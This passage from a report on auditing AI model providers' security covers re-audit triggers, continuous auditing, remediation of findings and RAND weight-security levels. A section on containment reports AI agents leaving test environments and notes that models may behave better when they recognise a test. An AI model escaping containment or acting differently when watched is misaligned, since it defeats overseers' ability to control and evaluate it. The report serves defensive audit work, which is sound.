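| Certification class change | The service moves to a different class of FedRAMP certification | The provider wants a different class for its government service |
| Routine recurring | Ongoing operations and the repair of vulnerabilities | Staff replace an encryption key on schedule |
| Transformative | The change adds, replaces or removes parts of the service | The provider replaces the system that controls access to the weights |
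| Adaptive | The change adjusts existing parts | The provider adjusts the settings of an existing filter |

Only a change of certification class automatically requires a new assessment. Routine, adaptive and transformative changes have their own notification rules. An early version of FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notifications* required no formal notice of routine changes, gave providers ten business days to report a completed adaptive change, and recommended bringing in a third-party assessor for a transformative change. These details may have changed since, but they show how the response can increase with the effect of the change.

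FedRAMP's 2025 draft used NIST's definition of a significant change as one likely to have a substantive effect on a system's security or privacy. Assessing whether an effect is likely and substantive still requires judgement. The draft excluded routine recurring work, but the current rules treat it as a type of significant change.

FedRAMP's experience also shows the risk of overly strict rules. Providers used to need the government's permission for significant changes. FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) describes this requirement as one of the largest incentives for companies to build separate government versions of their services. In February 2026, FedRAMP made a notification process widely available as an alternative.

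If every change to an audited cluster led to a full audit, a model provider might likewise keep that cluster unchanged for the auditors and let researchers do their real work elsewhere. Short, targeted tests make this less tempting.

Stricter rules can still make sense for a company with a poor record. An earlier edition of FedRAMP's rules allowed it to require a provider under a formal corrective action plan to delay significant changes or get approval in advance. A model provider's board could similarly require internal audit to test every new weights store until the company has fixed a serious finding.

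### Choosing between no action, a targeted test and a full re-audit

The table below sorts events by their effect on controls. "No action" means the change can wait for the annual audit, although the company still records it. A targeted test covers only the affected controls. A full re-audit covers all the controls in every affected environment. The AICM sets no deadlines for these responses, so the ones here are suggestions.

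| Event | Response | When |
|---|---|---|
| The company makes a change with the same people, tools and approved locations | No action | At the next annual audit |
| A new location will store full weights or sensitive training data | Targeted test | Before the files arrive, and again after three months |
| Many more people, or any new agents, gain access to the weights | Targeted test | Within 30 days |
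| The company replaces one important control, such as its login system | Targeted test | Before it relies on the new control |
| A new law or type of attack affects an existing control | Targeted test | Before the law applies, or within days if attackers are already using the method |
| An incident shows that a control failed | Targeted test | As soon as the company has contained the incident |
| Most controls in an environment change together | Full re-audit | Design before the change, and operation within six months |
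| An intruder may have altered logs, permissions or signing keys | Full re-audit | Once the company has restored systems it can trust |

If an event matches several rows, the company should choose the strongest response.

A **routine fine-tune**, in which engineers train an existing model a little further, needs no early audit if the job uses the approved pipeline, approved data and the existing weights store. A large provider may run hundreds of these jobs a month, and the annual auditor can test a sample. A fine-tune does need an early audit if engineers bypass the pipeline or start using a new kind of data, such as customers' private conversations. The Cloud Security Alliance's list includes retraining, so the company's policy should explain why routine jobs don't count as significant.

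A **new training cluster** needs a targeted test, even if it has the same design as an older one. If engineers built both clusters from the same configuration files, software can compare their settings, and the auditor can concentrate on what those files may not cover, such as who has administrator accounts, whether the logs reach the security team and who erases the disks. The first test should ideally use a dummy model, before any real checkpoint exists. A second test after three months can cover approvals, staff departures and an access review. If the cluster is in the provider's first data centre of its own, the auditor also has to test 18 data centre controls, which makes the test much closer to a full re-audit.

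A **move to another cloud** calls for a full re-audit of everything that moves. Each host has its own systems for permissions, keys and logs, so staff have to rebuild most of the controls, and the old host's audit report doesn't cover the new one. The auditor should examine the new design before the move and its operation afterwards. The auditor should also check the move by comparing the models' checksums on arrival and confirming that staff deleted the copies on the old cloud. If only the inference service moves, the auditor can leave the training cluster until its annual audit, except for any new connection between the two.

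A **stolen credential**, such as a password or access key, calls for a targeted test once the security team has disabled it. Suppose a key stolen from an engineer's laptop could read the stored model weights for nine days before anyone noticed. The auditor checks whether the logs support the company's account of what the thief read, why nine days passed without an alert, and whether other engineers have similar keys. If the key only gave access to an empty test server, a written record might be enough. But if the thief could have used the key to delete logs or change permissions, evidence the auditor needs may be gone, and the company needs a full re-audit.

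A **much more capable model** calls for a targeted review of how the controls are designed, even if the provider trains and stores it exactly like the previous one. The auditor asks which attackers the provider had in mind when it chose its controls, and whether the new model would attract stronger ones. The auditor also checks whether the provider runs the model as an agent on its own systems. If the agent can read the weights or change the monitoring settings, the auditor should test those permissions before the agent starts work. If the model has no new access and the assumptions about attackers still hold, the auditor has no reason to repeat last year's tests early.

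### How continuous auditing works

Software can check many controls every day, which makes the delay between audits matter less. Continuous auditing usually involves five steps:

1. The company turns a control into a precise rule, such as "only these 12 accounts can read the weights store".
2. Software with read-only access collects the current settings and logs.
3. It compares them with the rule and records the result and the time.
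4. If a check fails, it alerts the person responsible for the control.
5. It stores the results where the people who run the audited systems can't change them, and the auditor reviews both the results and the software.

The main advantage of frequent checks is that they find failures sooner. If a failure begins at a random time and continues until a check finds it, a check every *T* days finds it after *T*/2 days on average. The average delay is about six months with yearly checks, six and a half weeks with quarterly checks, and 12 hours with daily checks.

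Short failures are harder to catch. If a failure lasts *d* days and *d* is less than *T*, a check of the current settings has a *d*/*T* chance of catching it. For example, if someone makes the weights store readable by the whole company for two hours, a daily check has only about an 8% chance (2/24) of catching it. A log of every change to the settings would always record it, as long as nobody can turn the log off. Continuous auditing should therefore use event logs as well as regular snapshots.

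The company can also track some controls with a running metric, such as the share of departing staff who lose access within 24 hours. If 29 of 30 lost access in time last month, the result is 97%, and the auditor would want to know what the other person could still access.

### What STAR and FedRAMP have tried

The Cloud Security Alliance has worked on continuous auditing for years. In 2021, it published a paper on STAR Level 3, a tier above third-party audits in which companies would show that they continuously monitor and validate critical controls. It was also working with software suppliers on a proof of concept to show that companies could reach Level 3 with products already on the market.

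Continuous certification was still a plan in February 2026, when the Cloud Security Alliance wrote that its metrics "might be integrated within the STAR Program in the future". Companies can already use the metrics internally or in service-level agreements with customers.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Cloud Controls Matrix and CAIQ v4.1* (2026) describes a download that includes a catalogue of metrics for continuous auditing. The Alliance separately offers the controls in machine-readable formats, and its *Compliance Automation Revolution* describes a working group that is developing standard ways to automate assessments. The machine-readable formats save companies from typing 207 controls into their own software, but a company still has to decide which setting on which system proves that it operates a control.

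FedRAMP has included continuous checking in its rules under the name "Persistent Validation and Assessment". This was one of its Key Security Indicators, a short list of security results that providers have to demonstrate, until FedRAMP removed it and nine others in 2026. The removal doesn't mean FedRAMP has given up on continuous checking, since Significant Change Notifications left the list at the same time and still have their own rules. FedRAMP also warns providers that more than 150 rules apply in addition to the indicators.

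### What software cannot judge

Automated checks work best when a rule has a clear answer. Many audit questions don't:

| Software can check that | An auditor still has to judge |
|---|---|
| Only approved accounts can read the weights | Whether each person needs access |
| Every known cluster sends its logs | Whether the list of clusters is complete |
| Every model on a server has a valid signature | Whether the right people control the signing key |
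| The last red-team exercise took place within six months | Whether the testers tried hard enough |
| A setting has changed since yesterday | Whether the change is significant |

The company also decides what the software checks, and running an incomplete list of checks more often produces more reassuring results without covering what the list omits. The auditor should compare the software's rules with the AICM's specifications and test the software on a known failure, as with any other automated test.

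If the security team writes the rules, runs the software and investigates the alerts, the result is a self-assessment, even if a compliance vendor supplied the software. An independent auditor must be able to choose additional checks and see the failed results, including any that staff dismissed as false alarms.

Too many alerts can weaken a control as well. If the software raises 400 a day and staff close most of them without looking, it could flag the theft of the company's model weights without anyone noticing. An auditor can check a sample of closed alerts to find out what the person who closed each one did.

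For a model provider, daily checks are most useful for access to the weights, model signatures, encryption keys and the flow of logs. The provider can also use them to decide when to call an auditor, and the Cloud Security Alliance recommends using monitoring to trigger reassessments. For instance, if the number of accounts that can read the weights rises from 12 to 20, monitoring software can notify internal audit the same day.

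## Reporting findings and checking that they are fixed

A failed test shows a problem on one system. To report it as a finding, the auditor has to show which rule the company broke and why it matters. The company then has to fix the problem, and someone else has to check the fix.

### What a finding contains

GAO's *Additional GAGAS Requirements for Conducting Financial Audits*, a chapter of the US government's auditing standards, breaks a finding down into four elements. They suit security audits just as well. Suppose an auditor tries to load an altered dummy model and one server accepts it:

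- The **criterion** is what should happen: servers reject any model without a valid signature.
- The **condition** is what the auditor found: on 3 June, one of four inference clusters loaded the altered model.
- The **cause** is the reason for the difference: engineers switched off verification during an outage and forgot to switch it back on.
- The **effect** is what happened or could happen as a result: an intruder could have served customers an altered model.

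Internal auditors and management look for the cause of a finding together. A certification auditor must not suggest causes or solutions, according to the ISO rules reproduced in NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's accreditation board. The company has to analyse the cause itself, and the certification body decides whether to accept the analysis.

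The auditor also judges how severe each finding is from the likelihood and impact of harm. The IIA's *Communicating Results of Internal Audit Services* suggests "high" for a finding that exposes the organisation to unacceptable risk, "medium" for one that could become high if nobody deals with it, and "low" for minor or isolated problems. A single serious finding can outweigh many small ones, so the number of findings is a poor measure of how secure a company is.

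### Nonconformities, exceptions and opinions

ISO auditors and accountants use different terms for what they find, and the consequences differ too.

| Result | Meaning | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Minor nonconformity (ISO) | A lapse that doesn't stop the management system from achieving its intended results | The company can get its certificate once the certification body accepts its plan for a fix |
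| Major nonconformity (ISO) | A failure that affects the system's ability to achieve those results | The company gets no certificate until the certification body has verified the fix |
| Exception (SOC 2) | A control failed in at least one test | The accountant lists it in the report |
| Qualified opinion (SOC 2) | The accountant has a significant reservation about part of the system or its description | The company still gets its report, with the reservation in the opinion |

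Under the ISO definition quoted in the European Union Agency for Railways' *Major nonconformity*, several minor nonconformities about the same requirement can add up to a major one. If auditors find a major nonconformity at a certified company, the certification body reviews whether the company can keep its certificate. A serious or persistent failure leads to suspension, which makes the certificate temporarily invalid.

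**A SOC 2 report can have a clean, or "unqualified", opinion and still list exceptions.** Schellman describes exceptions as quite common. Linford & Company's *What Is an Unqualified Opinion Versus Other Report Opinions?* gives an example in which the auditor finds an error, then tests 15 more people and finds no more errors. The exception stays in the report, but the opinion is unqualified. Some guides, including Yawn's *An Expert's Guide to Reviewing SOC 2 Reports*, wrongly say that an unqualified opinion means the auditor found no issues.

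An accountant is more likely to qualify the opinion if no other control makes up for the failure. The Cloud Security Alliance gives the example of developers who can change live software without anyone noticing in time. Two results are worse than a qualified opinion. An adverse opinion means the problems are both serious and widespread, and a disclaimer means the accountant couldn't get enough evidence to give an opinion.

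An ISO certificate looks the same whether the auditors found no minor nonconformities or nine. A SOC 2 report with several exceptions may therefore look worse than a certificate, even if the certified company had just as many problems.

### The corrective action plan

The AICM's controls on audit management (A&A-05) and remediation (A&A-06) call for a plan to correct what auditors find. The Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines for the two controls add up to six steps:

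1. The company links each finding to a specific action, so that nobody can lose a finding in a general "security improvement project".
2. It names a person or team as the owner.
3. It sets a deadline according to risk, with a procedure for escalating serious findings and delays.
4. Accountable managers approve the plan, without gaining the power to close their own findings.
5. Someone tests the fix and keeps the results from before and after.
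6. The company regularly reports progress to those concerned, including engineering, risk and compliance teams.

The company should also compare reports from several years. If auditors find every year that former staff still have access, and the company removes that access each time, it has not fixed the cause.

Neither control sets a deadline for fixes. Certification bodies set their own, which vary a lot. Schellman's *What to Do When You Have an ISO-Related Nonconformities* (2022) allows 14 days for a plan and 30 for evidence of the immediate fix. For a major nonconformity, the company has 60 days to show that it has fixed the root cause. NQA's *Managing Non-Conformities* gives companies ten days to respond to major nonconformities, while SAI Global's *Non-Conformance Processes* normally allows 90 days to close or downgrade them. These are deadlines for keeping a certificate, but a company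 that finds an open route to its model weights should close it within hours.

Sometimes a company decides to accept a problem instead of fixing it. If the head of internal audit thinks that managers have accepted too much risk, the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) requires them to discuss it with senior management and, if that fails, with the board.

### Fixing the model, the data or the infrastructure

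The Cloud Security Alliance has auditors check that the company applies each fix at the right level, for example by retraining the model, curating the data or controlling access to the infrastructure. The right level depends on where the cause is and how quickly the company has to act.

Suppose a model repeats a customer's confidential contract because a copy was in the training data. Engineers might install an output filter, an infrastructure fix, the same day, but it protects only the routes that pass through it, and a differently worded request may get around it. Removing the contract from the dataset protects only models trained later. Retraining the current model on the cleaned data removes the contract from its weights, but can take weeks and cost a great deal. A sensible plan would start with the filter, clean the data next, and retrain at once only if the filter can't reduce the risk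 enough.

Testers have to choose a re-test that suits the fix. After a change to the model, they should repeat the original prompt and also try new ways to extract the contract, since the company may have trained the model to refuse only the original. They should also check that the change hasn't weakened other safeguards.

### An example: eleven former research staff

A fictional model provider moved its weights store to a new cloud account on 1 February. On 14 September, an auditor compares the store's permissions with the list of people who have left. Of the 48 research staff who left after the move, 11 still have keys that can read the weights. The company's own rule is to remove access within 24 hours.

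Only 11 of the 48 leavers ever had a key to the store, and the company did not remove access for any of them. Any of those keys could be used to copy a full model, so the auditor gives the finding a high severity. A certification body would probably call it a major nonconformity. In a SOC 2 report it would be an exception, and it could lead to a qualified opinion unless another control limited the danger. For example, if the store accepts connections only from the company's network, the keys may have been useless to people who had left. The auditor should test this by trying a dummy key from outside the network.

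The immediate fix takes an afternoon. The security team preserves the access logs, disables the 11 keys and tries each one to confirm that the store rejects it. It also changes any shared passwords that the 11 key holders knew, and checks whether former contractors or people who left other departments still have working keys.

The team then searches the logs for misuse. For each key, it looks for reads after the owner's last day. It finds none for ten of the keys. The eleventh has been used to read files every night since its owner left in May, always from the company's own cluster, where a program she wrote still runs with her key. An engineer matches the reads to the program's schedule and gives the program its own account. The team also looks for unusually large downloads in each person's final weeks, when they still had permission.

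The logs go back only 180 days, to 18 March, so they don't cover the first 26 days after the first of the 11 left on 20 February. According to the cloud bill, no more than 40 gigabytes left the store on any of those days, or at most 1,040 in total, about half the size of the company's 2,000-gigabyte model. However, the bill may omit free transfers to other accounts on the same cloud. The company can therefore report that it found no sign of misuse, but it can't report that none occurred. If the search had suggested that someone had altered logs or permissions, the company would need a full re-audit.

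The root cause is that the checklist for opening accounts doesn't mention leavers, so nobody added the new cloud account to the script that deletes leavers' keys. Managers had reviewed access to the store twice since the move but missed the problem because their list of names came from the company's login system, which had already dropped the people who had left.

The head of infrastructure owns the fix and has 60 days. Her team adds the account to the script and a step to the checklist, and managers now review a list taken from the store itself. The team also replaces permanent keys with temporary ones that stop working soon after a person loses the company login. An auditor who had no part in these changes then collects the evidence for closing the finding:

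| Question | Evidence that would justify closing the finding |
|---|---|
| Has the company removed the access? | Failed attempts with all 11 keys, and a new comparison of every permission with every leaver |
| Did anyone misuse it? | The log search, the explanation for the nightly reads, and a note of the 26-day gap |
| Does the script cover the store? | A dummy employee whose access ends within 24 hours of "leaving" |
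| Will it cover the next store? | A new test account that staff connect to the script by following the checklist |
| Would a manager notice a failure? | A dummy leaver whom the auditor plants in the permissions and the manager finds |
| Does the fix last? | Removal records for everyone who leaves in the next three months |

A screenshot of 11 disabled keys isn't enough to close the finding, because the next researcher to leave could keep access in the same way. Under Schellman's rules, a nonconformity stays open if the company has shown only a plan and a correction.

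The check in the last row takes longer than 60 days. According to NABCB, a certification body can accept documents as evidence and confirm them at a later audit, so it could close the finding on the first five rows and check the sixth at the next surveillance visit. Internal auditors don't have to meet the 60-day deadline and should keep the finding open for the full three months.

### How a customer reads the report

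A SOC 2 report can be very long, but a customer can find the main points in a few places. Readers new to these reports can practise on the Cloud Security Alliance's *Illustrative Type 2 SOC 2® Report* (2023), a sample that includes CCM criteria. The reading order below draws on the questions in Deloitte's *Reviewing third-party SOC reports* (2025).

1. **Scope.** Section 3 describes the system. If it doesn't mention the weights store, the report would not reveal the 11 former staff.
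2. **Period.** QuesTek Innovations' *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2® Type 2)* (2025), from a company that makes materials-design software, covers only the three months to 26 February 2024. A period that short may include just one quarterly access review.
3. **Opinion.** Section 1 contains the accountant's opinion. If it is qualified, the customer should find out which criterion the company missed and whether it affects the service they use.
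4. **Exceptions.** Section 4 lists the tests and results. Compass IT Compliance's *How to Read a SOC 2 Report* points out a third kind of result besides a pass and an exception: "no instances of occurrence". The accountant couldn't test the control because the event that triggers it never happened, so the customer shouldn't count it as a pass.
5. **Management's responses.** The company may explain an exception in Section 5, which the accountant doesn't audit. "We have removed the 11 accounts and updated our process" is only the company's word unless the accountant tested the fix.
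6. **Controls left to the customer.** The report lists these, but the accountant doesn't test whether customers operate them. A model provider may expect customers to cancel the API keys of their own former staff, and a customer that forgets has the same problem as the provider in the example.

The customer should then ask for evidence that the provider has fixed any exception that matters. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) has auditors check whether customers require this of their suppliers. If a fix has to wait, someone at the customer should formally accept the risk. The next year's report will show whether the same control failed again.

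### What is public and what is confidential

| Document | Who can usually read it | What it reveals about findings |
|---|---|---|
| STAR registry entry | Anyone | The type of assessment, but no audit findings |
| AI-CAIQ questionnaire | Anyone | Gaps that the company admits |
| ISO certificate | Anyone, if the company or a registry publishes it | Nothing |
| ISO audit report | The company and its certification body | All nonconformities |
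| SOC 2 report | Customers who sign a confidentiality agreement | Tests, exceptions and the opinion |
| SOC 3 report, a short public version of SOC 2 | Anyone | The opinion, without the detailed tests and results |

Buyers can also ask the certification body about a certificate. NABCB's checklist requires the body to give the certificate's status and scope on request, except in rare cases where the certified company has asked for limits, for example for security reasons. Asking is a quick way to discover a suspension that the company hasn't mentioned.

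Some full SOC 2 reports are public. METR chose to publish its own. OneTrust (2025) and *Type 2 SOC 2 2024* (2024) from ContractPodAi, which sells AI contract software, are on the open web even though their pages are marked "Proprietary" and "Confidential".

### Arguments for and against wider publication

The best reason to publish more is that stolen or altered models can harm people who aren't customers and have no right to see the report. Small customers would benefit too, since they often lack the bargaining power to get answers about an exception. Publication also lets outsiders compare reports. The copied sentences in the Delve files became known only after someone leaked hundreds of reports and a reader compared them.

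The main argument against publishing findings is that a list of failed controls, with the names of the systems involved, would help an attacker, especially before the company has fixed them. Publication could also make audits less honest. Staff may be less open with an auditor whose findings will be public, and a company that pays its auditor has more reason to press for a narrow scope or a milder rating. Readers might also misjudge which company is more secure, because a thorough auditor may report five exceptions where a careless one reports none.

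These objections apply mostly to the details. A model provider could safely publish the scope, the period, the auditor's name, the opinion, and the number of findings at each level of severity, including how many are still open. It could add a short account of each serious finding after an auditor has re-tested the fix. In the example, the public would learn that 11 former staff had kept access to the weights for up to seven months, that the company found no sign of misuse, and that its logs did not cover 26 of those days.

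## What a passed audit does not show, in security or in law

Suppose the model provider with the 11 former researchers fixes the problem and passes its next audit with no exceptions. That result is direct evidence only that the listed controls operated in the systems and period the auditor covered. Customers often also conclude that a capable attacker could not steal the model and that the model behaves safely. The auditor tested neither conclusion, so both need other evidence.

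### How an attacker gets past working controls

An auditor checks a control against a rule, and the rule rarely specifies how strong an attacker the control has to stop. Suppose 12 people can read a model's stored weights, a manager has approved each of them, and the company revokes leavers' access within 24 hours. The access controls all pass. Even with every one of them working as written, a criminal group could steal the weights by bribing one of the 12, or an intelligence service could steal them by exploiting a flaw in the storage software that its maker doesn't know about.

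A company that wants to know whether its controls are strong enough first has to describe the attacker. In a 2024 report for RAND, an American research organisation, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined five security levels for model weights, each tied to a stronger kind of attacker than the one before. The report identifies 38 distinct ways to attack the weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. Nevo and colleagues estimated how feasible each attack is for different attackers and proposed protections that would roughly achieve each level.

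| Level | Whom the company can probably stop | An example of such an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Someone who tries leaked passwords over a weekend |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | A skilled hacker with a few weeks to spare |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders | A gang that pays an engineer for access |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by the most capable state agencies | An agency that attacks many companies at once |
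| SL5 | Those agencies' top-priority operations | The same agency with years to prepare and methods nobody has published |

A passed AICM audit doesn't correspond to any of these levels. For example, two providers can both pass MDS-09, the control on signing models, because their servers reject unsigned models. One might keep its private key in a file on an ordinary server, while the other keeps it in tamper-resistant hardware that two people have to unlock together. An intruder who takes over the first provider's server could sign an altered model, but couldn't do so at the second provider.

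An auditor can use the levels to make a control audit more demanding:

1. The company names the strongest attacker it intends to stop.
2. It lists the main routes to the weights, including staff, suppliers, software flaws and physical access, and explains what would stop that attacker on each route.
3. Outside testers try some of the routes with comparable time, money and skill.
4. The auditor checks the results and whether the company fixed what the testers found.

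Testing by simulated attack works reasonably well up to SL3, because a company can hire people to imitate a criminal gang. No commercial tester can imitate an intelligence agency that can work on an attack for years, so a claim to have reached SL4 or SL5 depends largely on expert judgement. The levels are based on estimates, and the proposed protections are preliminary benchmarks without a pass mark. If a provider announces that it has reached SL3, a customer should ask whether anyone outside the provider agrees. The attacker categories may also need revising, since a small group that uses AI models to find software flaws can do work that once needed a larger team.

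RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the idea beyond weights to the methods and design know-how that make models better. It lists 44 ways to attack them and has five levels of its own. Unlike weights, which are files, an insight can leave the company through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Checksums, signatures and storage permissions give little protection against that, so a company could pass every test of its weights store and still lose the knowledge needed to train a similar model.

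RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) sets out a design for serving models at SL5. The design strictly separates systems from one another and includes data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction. A company can't add protections like these in the weeks before an audit, because some have to be part of the building or the hardware. A provider that wants the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029 has to start planning now, and may need government help with some of the work.

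### Do certified companies have fewer breaches?

If certified companies had far fewer breaches, customers could rely on the certificate without understanding each control. Some published figures suggest that they do, though the one from HITRUST, an American organisation that certifies information security, mostly in healthcare, is weak evidence. HITRUST has reported breaches in fewer than 1% of the environments it certified, but it earns money from the certificates and depends on its customers to report their breaches. The figure also has no comparison group, so nobody can tell what the rate would have been without certification.

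The British government has reported that organisations with Cyber Essentials, a certificate for basic technical controls, make 92% fewer cyber insurance claims than those without it. This figure does have a comparison group, but the government also promotes the scheme, and organisations that choose to get certified may have been more careful to begin with.

A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Of 1,000 companies, half are well run and have a 2% chance of a breach each year. The other half are badly run and have a 6% chance. Certification has no effect on the chance of a breach, but 80% of the well-run companies get certified and only 20% of the badly run ones do.

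| | Well run | Badly run | Expected breaches | Breach rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 400 | 100 | 14 | 2.8% |
| Not certified | 100 | 400 | 26 | 5.2% |

The certified companies have 46% fewer breaches, although certification did not cause the difference. A customer choosing between two suppliers could still use the certificate as a sign of a well-run company. But a regulator would not reduce breaches by making certification compulsory, because the badly run companies would get the certificate and still have a 6% breach rate.

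The bias can also run the other way. A company with good logs discovers breaches that another would never notice, so certified companies may report more of them. A better study would offer free audits to a random selection of companies, as in the Gujarat experiment, and have the same investigators look for breaches both in those companies and in a group that wasn't offered audits. If certification cut the yearly breach rate from 5% to 2.5%, the study would need about 900 companies in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

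A frontier developer would learn little about its own situation even from that study. Stelling and colleagues scored only 12 such companies, too few to compare statistically, and intelligence agencies would never target most of the companies in a general study. Any evidence that certification prevents model theft will probably have to come from testing particular controls against particular attacks.

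### Agents that leave their test environments

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that AI agents left test environments at OpenAI in July 2026 and that Anthropic and Meta have disclosed similar incidents. Several AICM controls are relevant to such incidents, although most of these controls date from when intruders were human.

| Control | What an auditor can test | What remains unknown |
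|---|---|---|
| I&S-03, network security | Whether a program in the test environment can connect to a forbidden address | Whether an agent could misuse a permitted connection, such as one for downloading software |
| I&S-05, separate environments | Whether a test account works on production systems | Whether there is a path between the two that nobody has listed |
| IAM-18, agents' tools | Whether the system refuses a forbidden tool | What an agent could achieve by combining permitted tools |
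| LOG-03, security monitoring | Whether a staged escape raises an alert | Whether an agent would avoid doing what triggers the alert |
| SEF-04, testing incident response | Whether staff can stop a running agent in a drill | Whether they would notice a real escape in time |

The auditor should run these tests in the evaluation environment as well as in production. A company may take less care over the evaluation environment because it holds no customer data, but staff try out new models there, sometimes with the safety filters turned off.

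The controls limit what an agent can do, but permissions and drill logs cannot show whether it will try to get out. That depends on the model, so testers have to give the model tasks in which breaking a rule would help it succeed, and watch what it does over many runs.

Behavioural tests also have limits. If a model makes no attempt to escape in 1,000 independent runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, or 3,000 attempts in a million runs. The results are also less informative if the model recognises that it is being tested and behaves better as a result. A company therefore needs evidence about both containment and behaviour. Strong containment can make a model with worrying tendencies fairly safe to run, and good behavioural test results are a poor reason to leave the network open.

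### Audits that cover safety as well as security

The most detailed proposal for combining the two comes from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit founded by Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI adviser. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that outside auditors with access to confidential information should examine a frontier developer as a whole. The audits would cover four kinds of risk:

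- people misusing the model, for example for cyberattacks
- the model behaving in ways that nobody intended
- theft of, or tampering with, models and data
- harm that develops through people's use of AI, such as emotional dependence.

For each risk, the auditors would check whether the company's claims are true, and then compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. An AICM audit covers much of the third risk but only parts of the others.

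Brundage and colleagues want to examine whole companies because an auditor can be right about one part and wrong about the overall risk, which they call an abstraction error. For example, a company may protect its public API well and its training clusters badly, and a narrow audit can miss the clusters. The auditor may test the flagship model but not a version with fewer safeguards made for one customer. Or engineers may give the model a new tool a week after the test, so the result no longer applies to what customers use.

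The proposal includes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much an auditor has checked. They are unrelated to RAND's levels, which describe attackers.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditors can use | Feasibility in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with safety filters on and off, some internal documents and a few interviews | Possible already |
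| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months | Some access to the models' internals, training logs, records of computing use, past incidents and interviews across the company | Expected by mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, and authority to examine any concern | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Enough knowledge of the models, hardware and management to detect active deception | Not yet feasible |

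Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At either level, auditors may find honest mistakes but are less likely to detect deliberate deception. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report, which relied mainly on the company's own answers, among the first AAL-1 audits. Such an audit can therefore involve less direct inspection than a thorough test of who can read the model's weights.

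A narrower alternative builds on accounting. Desai describes a joint offering from the AICPA and AIUC, the company behind AIUC-1, that pairs a SOC 2 examination with an AIUC-1 certification and includes quarterly technical tests of AI agents. For a company that sells agents, this is more practical than AVERI's proposal because the criteria and audit firms already exist. It isn't designed to check whether the developer of the underlying model protected its weights or told the truth about its training.

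AVERI's broader approach has practical problems. Safety has few agreed standards to audit against, and Krywko (2026) warns in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Brundage and colleagues respond that each finding should state the conditions it applies to, such as the model version and its tools, and should lapse when those change. They also want a body like the PCAOB to supervise the auditors. Some of Brundage's co-authors work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI systems and could gain from the demand for audits. Brundage explains in *The Launch of AVERI* that AVERI plans pilot audits but sees itself as a research institute.

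Until such audits are common, a customer can ask for a control audit and a separate safety evaluation, and check that both apply to the model it will use. If the evaluators tested a version from March and the provider released another in June, the customer should ask what changed and who tested the changes.

### Why safety audits depend on basic controls

Defenders of control audits can reasonably reply that most attackers aren't intelligence agencies. Many use stolen passwords, old accounts and unpatched software, and ordinary controls work well against all three. If 11 former researchers still have keys to the weights store, revoking those keys is more urgent than defending against secret state techniques. Closing the easy routes also forces stronger attackers to spend more time and take more risks.

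Safety evaluations need these controls too. Suppose testers spend six weeks on a model and find that it refuses to help with dangerous chemistry. Their result is useful to customers only if several ordinary controls work:

- **Signatures and checksums** show that the model on the servers is the one they tested.
- **Change records** show whether engineers have since altered the filters, tools or instructions around it.
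- **An inventory** shows whether the company runs other versions that the testers never saw.
- **Access controls** keep the weights from thieves, who could run the model without the company's filters.

Brundage and colleagues make the last point themselves, and they would also have AAL-2 auditors check that the audited models match the ones in use. A provider that can't list its models or say who changed them should fix that before a serious safety audit. Otherwise, the evaluators will spend expensive weeks working out what to test.

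Controls are easier to audit than model behaviour, so a company may put its money and attention into the audits it knows how to pass. A board can guard against this by asking for a separate budget and a separate report for safety testing.

### What an audit counts for under the EU AI Act

A provider can't show that it complies with the EU AI Act just by passing an AICM audit. In Bregkou's mapping, the Act fully matches 50 of the 247 controls (20%), partly matches 112 (45%) and has no equivalent for 85 (34%). She explains that the Act focuses on subjects such as transparency, risk assessment and human oversight, and doesn't prescribe infrastructure security.

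These figures measure how much of the AICM appears in the Act, not how much of the Act a company meets by following the AICM. A provider could protect its models and data centres perfectly and still lack the copyright policy that the Act requires. Under A&A-04, an auditor checks that the company verifies its compliance with relevant laws, but this check is not a legal opinion on whether the company complies.

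The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI is a closer match for a security audit. Its safety and security chapter applies to models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, whose failures could do harm on a large scale. The main terms on security and outside review, as summarised in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), are:

- **A security goal.** The company states which attackers its protections are meant to stop, taking into account what its models can do now and are likely to do later.
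- **Protection for the model's whole life.** This lasts until the company publishes the weights or securely deletes them. The code lists specific measures, and a company that departs from most of them has to show that its alternative protects the model equally well. Models less capable than one that anybody can download are exempt.
- **A report to the EU's AI Office.** By the time of release, the company explains how its measures achieve the security goal. It includes or links to reports from outside evaluators and independent security reviewers, as far as confidentiality allows. If it used no outside evaluator, it has to justify that.
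- **Assurance for the board.** The board's assurance on risk management can come from outside auditors as well as internal ones.
- **Access after release.** Enough independent evaluators receive free access to the most advanced versions, including some with minimal safety restrictions.
- **Incident reports.** The company reports a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model within five days of learning about it.

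The security goal specifies an attacker, which the AICM does not. A provider could set its goal at RAND's SL3, use an AICM audit as evidence that its controls operated, and hire testers to find out whether those controls would stop a criminal gang. But the provider writes its own goal and could choose a modest one that is easy to meet, so a reader of the report should judge the goal before the evidence.

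The EU has had the power to enforce its rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can request information, demand access to a model or order a recall. A clean audit report would help a provider answer such a request, but it wouldn't prevent one.

### California and New York

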